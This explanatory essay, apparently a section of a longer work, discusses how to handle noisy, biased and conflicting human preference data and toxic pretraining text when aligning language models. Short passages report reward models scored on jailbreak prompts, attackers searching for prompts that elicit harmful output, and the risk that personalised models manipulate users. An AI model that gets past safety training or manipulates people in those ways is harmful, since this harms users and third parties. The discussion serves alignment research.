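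People's stated preferences can also depend on how a team asks the question. People often choose a safe gamble over a risky one but then put a higher price on the risky one. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) shows that a stable preference could produce this pattern if choosing and pricing are noisy in different ways, though economists have usually concluded that such people have no stable preference. A filter that compares an annotator's ratings with their pairwise choices could therefore flag contradictions even when the annotator's preference never changed. Non-attitudes do less damage here, since random answers pull the pooled share towards 50% without changing which response leads.

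The example also assumes that preference strengths are comparable between people. Suppose B's supporters have a gap of only 0.5, like A's, but answer with a sixth as much noise because they read more carefully. The answers would look the same, with 39% for A, but A would now have the higher average utility. One comparison per person is not enough to check the assumption. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) makes it explicit by giving all users the same β.

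Comparing an annotator only with themselves avoids part of the problem. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use response times this way, because people tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger. Some people are simply quick, so the method ranks each annotator's comparisons separately, from fastest to slowest, and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger gaps. If s_j is the gap that the model predicts for the j-th fastest of k choices, the probability of the ranking is

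Π_j exp(s_j) / [1 + exp(s_j) + exp(s_(j+1)) + … + exp(s_k)]

For a single comparison, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. In simulations with artificial annotators who worked at different speeds, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Shuffling the response times removed this advantage, so it came from the times. A team that discards response times and annotator codes when cleaning a dataset can't use this method. The method still doesn't show whether one annotator's strong preference is as strong as another's.

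### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Wavering is only one way people depart from perfectly rational choice. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how such departures affect attempts to infer what someone wants. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's goals well enough to check the inference.

Each simulated person moves through a small world and collects rewards. A rational person values a situation s by

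V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here a is an action, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that it leads from situation s to situation s′, r is the reward, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Changing one part of the formula produces one kind of irrationality. For example, a smaller γ makes the person short-sighted, and inflating the chance of good outcomes makes them optimistic. The researchers watched the person act and used Bayes' rule to infer which of 64 possible sets of rewards the person had.

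The researchers could infer more about what a person valued from seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they tested than from perfect rationality, provided they used the correct model of how the person chose. This result is for 30 observed steps, with each kind of irrationality at its most favourable degree. More extreme irrationality often made inference worse. In one small world, a rational person always walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted person goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1, which reveals its value.

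The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four possible sets of goals. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically whatever their goals, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about those goals. When drivers planned three steps ahead, their behaviour revealed roughly half of what there was to learn about their goals.

Behaviour reveals a person's goals only to the extent that it would change if the goals did. A person who always picks the better of two options shows only which is better, but if they pick it 62% or 95% of the time, that rate also shows how much better it is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some simple cases noisy choices identify the rewards completely and rational choices reveal nothing about them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) similarly proves that perfectly consistent preferences between sequences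 of actions can fit two sets of rewards with different optimal behaviour. To decide whether to risk a terrible outcome for an excellent one, an AI system needs information about how much the outcomes differ in value, not just their order.

The advantage disappears if the model of the person's irrationality is badly wrong. When the researchers treated every irrational person as noisily rational, meaning someone who usually picks the better option but makes random slips, the resulting inferences could be worse than the initial guesses. For example, if a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby, this model implies that the larger reward further away can't be worth much more. Bradley–Terry makes the same assumption about comparisons, so it has the same weakness when annotators share a systematic bias.

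An approximate model was often good enough. Knowing the kind of irrationality but not its exact degree usually gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality. This is encouraging for biases that a team can measure. If annotators favour whichever response appears first, the team can keep their answers and add a term b for the bias:

P(first response wins) = σ(r_first − r_second + b)

It can estimate b by showing some pairs in both orders. If it has no reasonable model of a bias, keeping the affected answers is riskier. The study doesn't show how often real annotators' biases would help, because it covers only simulated people in small worlds and one driving task.

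### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include a bias that the reward model cannot represent, the annotator's identity, and the instructions the annotator followed.

In one example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks its users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This saves most users a small inconvenience, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

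Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from the information, while the other 20% gain 20 units. The average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. If everyone answers consistently, users choose the information in only 20% of comparisons. Logistic noise in their answers raises that to 42%, which is still less than half. With the same noise, but a loss of only 0.2 units for high-income users, it would be 56%. Keeping inconsistent answers in the data therefore protects a minority with strong preferences only when the majority's preference is mild.

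Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) · Σ_b P(a beats b)

Here |A| is the number of responses, and the sum covers all of them. A response's Borda count is its average win rate when annotators compare every pair equally often. As with IPO, deleting some comparisons can therefore change which response ranks first, even if every remaining label is correct.

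The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, but not in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons alone. The Borda count tends to give extreme preferences less weight than average utility does. That hurts the low-income students, but the researchers point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport. Someone who wants A to win can vote against A's strongest rival whenever it is compared with another response, which lowers the rival's Borda count.

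Hidden context can also enter when a team merges datasets. In half of Anthropic-HH, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the two combined, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each jailbreak came with one safe response and one harmful one.

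| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional and cautious, both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model predicts a range of scores for each response, like the reward model that Zhang and colleagues built to find divided pairs. The cautious version uses a score near the bottom of that range, which penalizes responses that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. Its jailbreak rate was roughly half that of the standard model trained on both halves, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 2 points lower. The test measured only which prepared responses the reward models scored higher, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained with them would behave.

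The distributional model also revealed a conflict in the merged data. Using the text alone, it could explain 63% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 53% for the harmlessness data and 41% for both together. A filter that treated the conflict as label noise could delete many of the safety judgements and so remove this warning sign. A team that knows which instructions each annotator followed can avoid the problem by recording them and training a separate reward model for each set of instructions.

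### Separating values from errors

All these methods need some assumption about how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this assumption can't be learned from behaviour alone, however much of it is observed. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R).

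Suppose an annotator always chooses the longer of two responses. At least three explanations fit:

- The annotator values length and chooses well.
- The annotator values brevity and always chooses the wrong response.
- The annotator has no preference and picks the longer response out of habit.

All three explanations predict the same choice in every future comparison, so collecting more comparisons would not help distinguish them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two physical theories are equally useful in practice if they always make the same predictions. This does not hold for explanations of a person's values, because a model that acts on the first explanation will write at length and one that acts on the second will be brief.

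Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits a person's behavior does not help identify what the person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Each explanation is a pair (p, R), where R is what the person wants and p is how they pursue it. Any such pair has an opposite, (−p, −R), in which the person wants the reverse and consistently fails to get it. Adding two minus signs makes the program only slightly longer, so the opposite is about as simple.

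Some absurd explanations may even be simpler than the true one. A realistic account of human error has to explain many details, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The habit explanation only has to describe the behaviour. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it depends on measuring simplicity by program length in a reasonable programming language.

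Calling an answer a mistake requires an assumption about what people want or how they go wrong, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. Common cleaning rules contain such assumptions too.

| Cleaning rule | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Delete answers that the annotator later withdraws | The later judgement is closer to what the person values |
| Delete very fast answers | People need time to express a real preference |
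| Delete answers that differ from the majority | People want much the same things, so unusual choices are slips |
| Keep the answer a person gives most often | People usually choose what they value, and strength doesn't matter |

A filter for careless work flags very fast answers, while Kaufmann and colleagues treat a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference. Both assumptions are reasonable, but a team that uses both needs other evidence, such as attention checks, to distinguish careless answers from strong preferences.

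People work out one another's values every day, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Asking annotators what they meant is often sensible, but their replies are also behaviour, and something as minor as the order of the questions can change them. Almost everyone would accept that a person who hits the wrong key and corrects it at once has made a mistake, so not all cleaning is arbitrary. But a high score from an error detector cannot by itself justify deleting a preference, because the detector already relies on assumptions about what counts as an error.

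### Preserving, personalising or settling disagreement

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank want developers to preserve variation for its own sake. They recommend choosing annotators to represent the people a model will serve, publishing each person's answers, and collecting ratings as well as comparisons. They also suggest measuring "minority regret", or how much worse a shared model serves a minority than a model designed for that group would.

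Some evidence suggests that preserving variation also improves behaviour. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares five ways of handling disagreement before training. Keeping every rating reduced the model's toxicity score by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158, using one rating at random by 0.146, and keeping only unanimous items by 0.039. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, so most of the benefit may come from graded labels rather than from knowing who gave which answer. Requiring unanimity probably also left much less data to train on, which could explain part of its poor result. Toxicity is also only one measure, and a more cautious model would tend to do well on it.

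Saving every answer does not preserve annotators' views if they hide them. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes workers who give the answers they think the client wants because disagreeing could cost them pay. People who check a model's suggested labels also tend to accept plausible suggestions. In both cases, views can be lost before there is a dataset to clean. The review's treatment of disagreement as a "high-fidelity signal" is less convincing, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues found many errors mixed in with legitimate variation.

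Preserving different answers in the data doesn't guarantee varied behaviour either. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that a method designed to respect diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one target. Personalising models is one way to avoid this. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training for an average user produces a model that suits hardly anyone. In the example with A and B, we can compare the options by how much better off people are, on average, than if they all got the response they like less.

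| What people get | Average gain in utility |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 0.3 |
| Everyone gets B | 1.2 |
| Each person gets their favourite | 1.5 |

Personalising gives the best result here, and it doesn't require comparing strengths between people. A developer may not need a separate model for each user, because Brodkey and colleagues' method learns one model that responds differently to different groups, which may overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring the results with other ratings. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which treats everyone alike. Small groups remain a problem, because the guarantee depends on how many members the method has learned from. A group that makes up 1% of users needs a total sample about ten times as large as a group that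 makes up 10%.

Gârbacea acknowledges serious risks. A model that knows someone's tastes and weaknesses could manipulate them, shield them from other views, reveal private information, or entrench their current values by never challenging them. Another objection is that people can't hold a model to a common standard if it behaves differently for everyone. Gârbacea replies with "bounded personalisation", in which tone, length and technical level vary between users, but factual accuracy and protection from harm do not. Sensitive topics fall in between and need safeguards such as user control.

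This works well for tone and length, but it doesn't settle the hardest disagreements. Annotators disagree about which content is harmful, so someone still has to decide what counts as harmful. If a user asks for a stranger's home address, the model's answer affects the stranger, so the user's preferences can't be the only ones that count.

Such rules need a single answer, but it doesn't have to come from filtering the training data. Xu and colleagues draw a comparison with a court that issues one binding ruling and publishes the dissenting opinions. A developer could likewise keep everyone's judgements, state how it reached a rule, and revisit the rule later. Counting each person equally would favour A in the example, while adding up the strength of their preferences would favour B. Equal votes are harder to manipulate and don't require comparing strength of preference between people, but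 they can sacrifice something vital to a few for a small convenience to many. Choosing between the two methods is a moral decision, and a team that replaces wavering answers with fixed ones has made part of that decision without saying so.

### Toxic text in pretraining

Teams also clean pretraining text, often by removing abusive material. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that keeping some of this material can make a model easier to steer away from abuse later. The experiment concerns the content of the text, not label errors. A model learns what abuse looks like from abusive posts in pretraining, but it learns to produce abuse from preference labels that wrongly favour abusive responses.

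The idea comes from how networks store concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than its internal space has dimensions, so the directions that represent different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max_(j≠i) |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i is the unit vector for concept i. In a tiny network, a concept that rarely appeared in training was more entangled than the others, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap. If a model's training data contained little abuse, suppressing the concept of abuse may therefore disturb unrelated concepts.

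The researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They used the same amount of filtered web text for each version and varied the share of training data that came from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content, from 0% to 25%. Simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with 25% 4chan data than from that of the model trained with none.

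The table compares training data containing no 4chan text with data containing 10%, the share that worked best with steering. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and are based on the models' continuations of prompts from the ToxiGen set.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity with no 4chan text | Toxicity with 10% 4chan text |
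|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Training on 4chan text made the model more toxic without steering but less toxic with it. Weak steering barely affected the 4chan-trained model's ability to predict ordinary text (its loss rose from 2.62 to 2.65). Strong steering raised its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the strongly steered model trained without 4chan text. With weak steering, the 4chan-trained model was less toxic and better at predicting ordinary text than the strongly steered model trained without 4chan text.

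The evidence of robustness to deliberate attacks was weaker. Without steering, attackers who searched for prompts that would produce harmful output succeeded about 80% of the time against both models. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time against the model trained without 4chan text and 38.5% of the time against the one trained with 10%. With only 200 prompts, that difference could be due to chance.

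The best share of toxic text may be quite different for larger models, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment. Their models with 4chan text also trained on more text overall, so a version with the same amount of extra harmless text would have been a fairer comparison. The benefit also depends on treatment after pretraining, and a developer who releases the model without it would get only the increase in toxicity.
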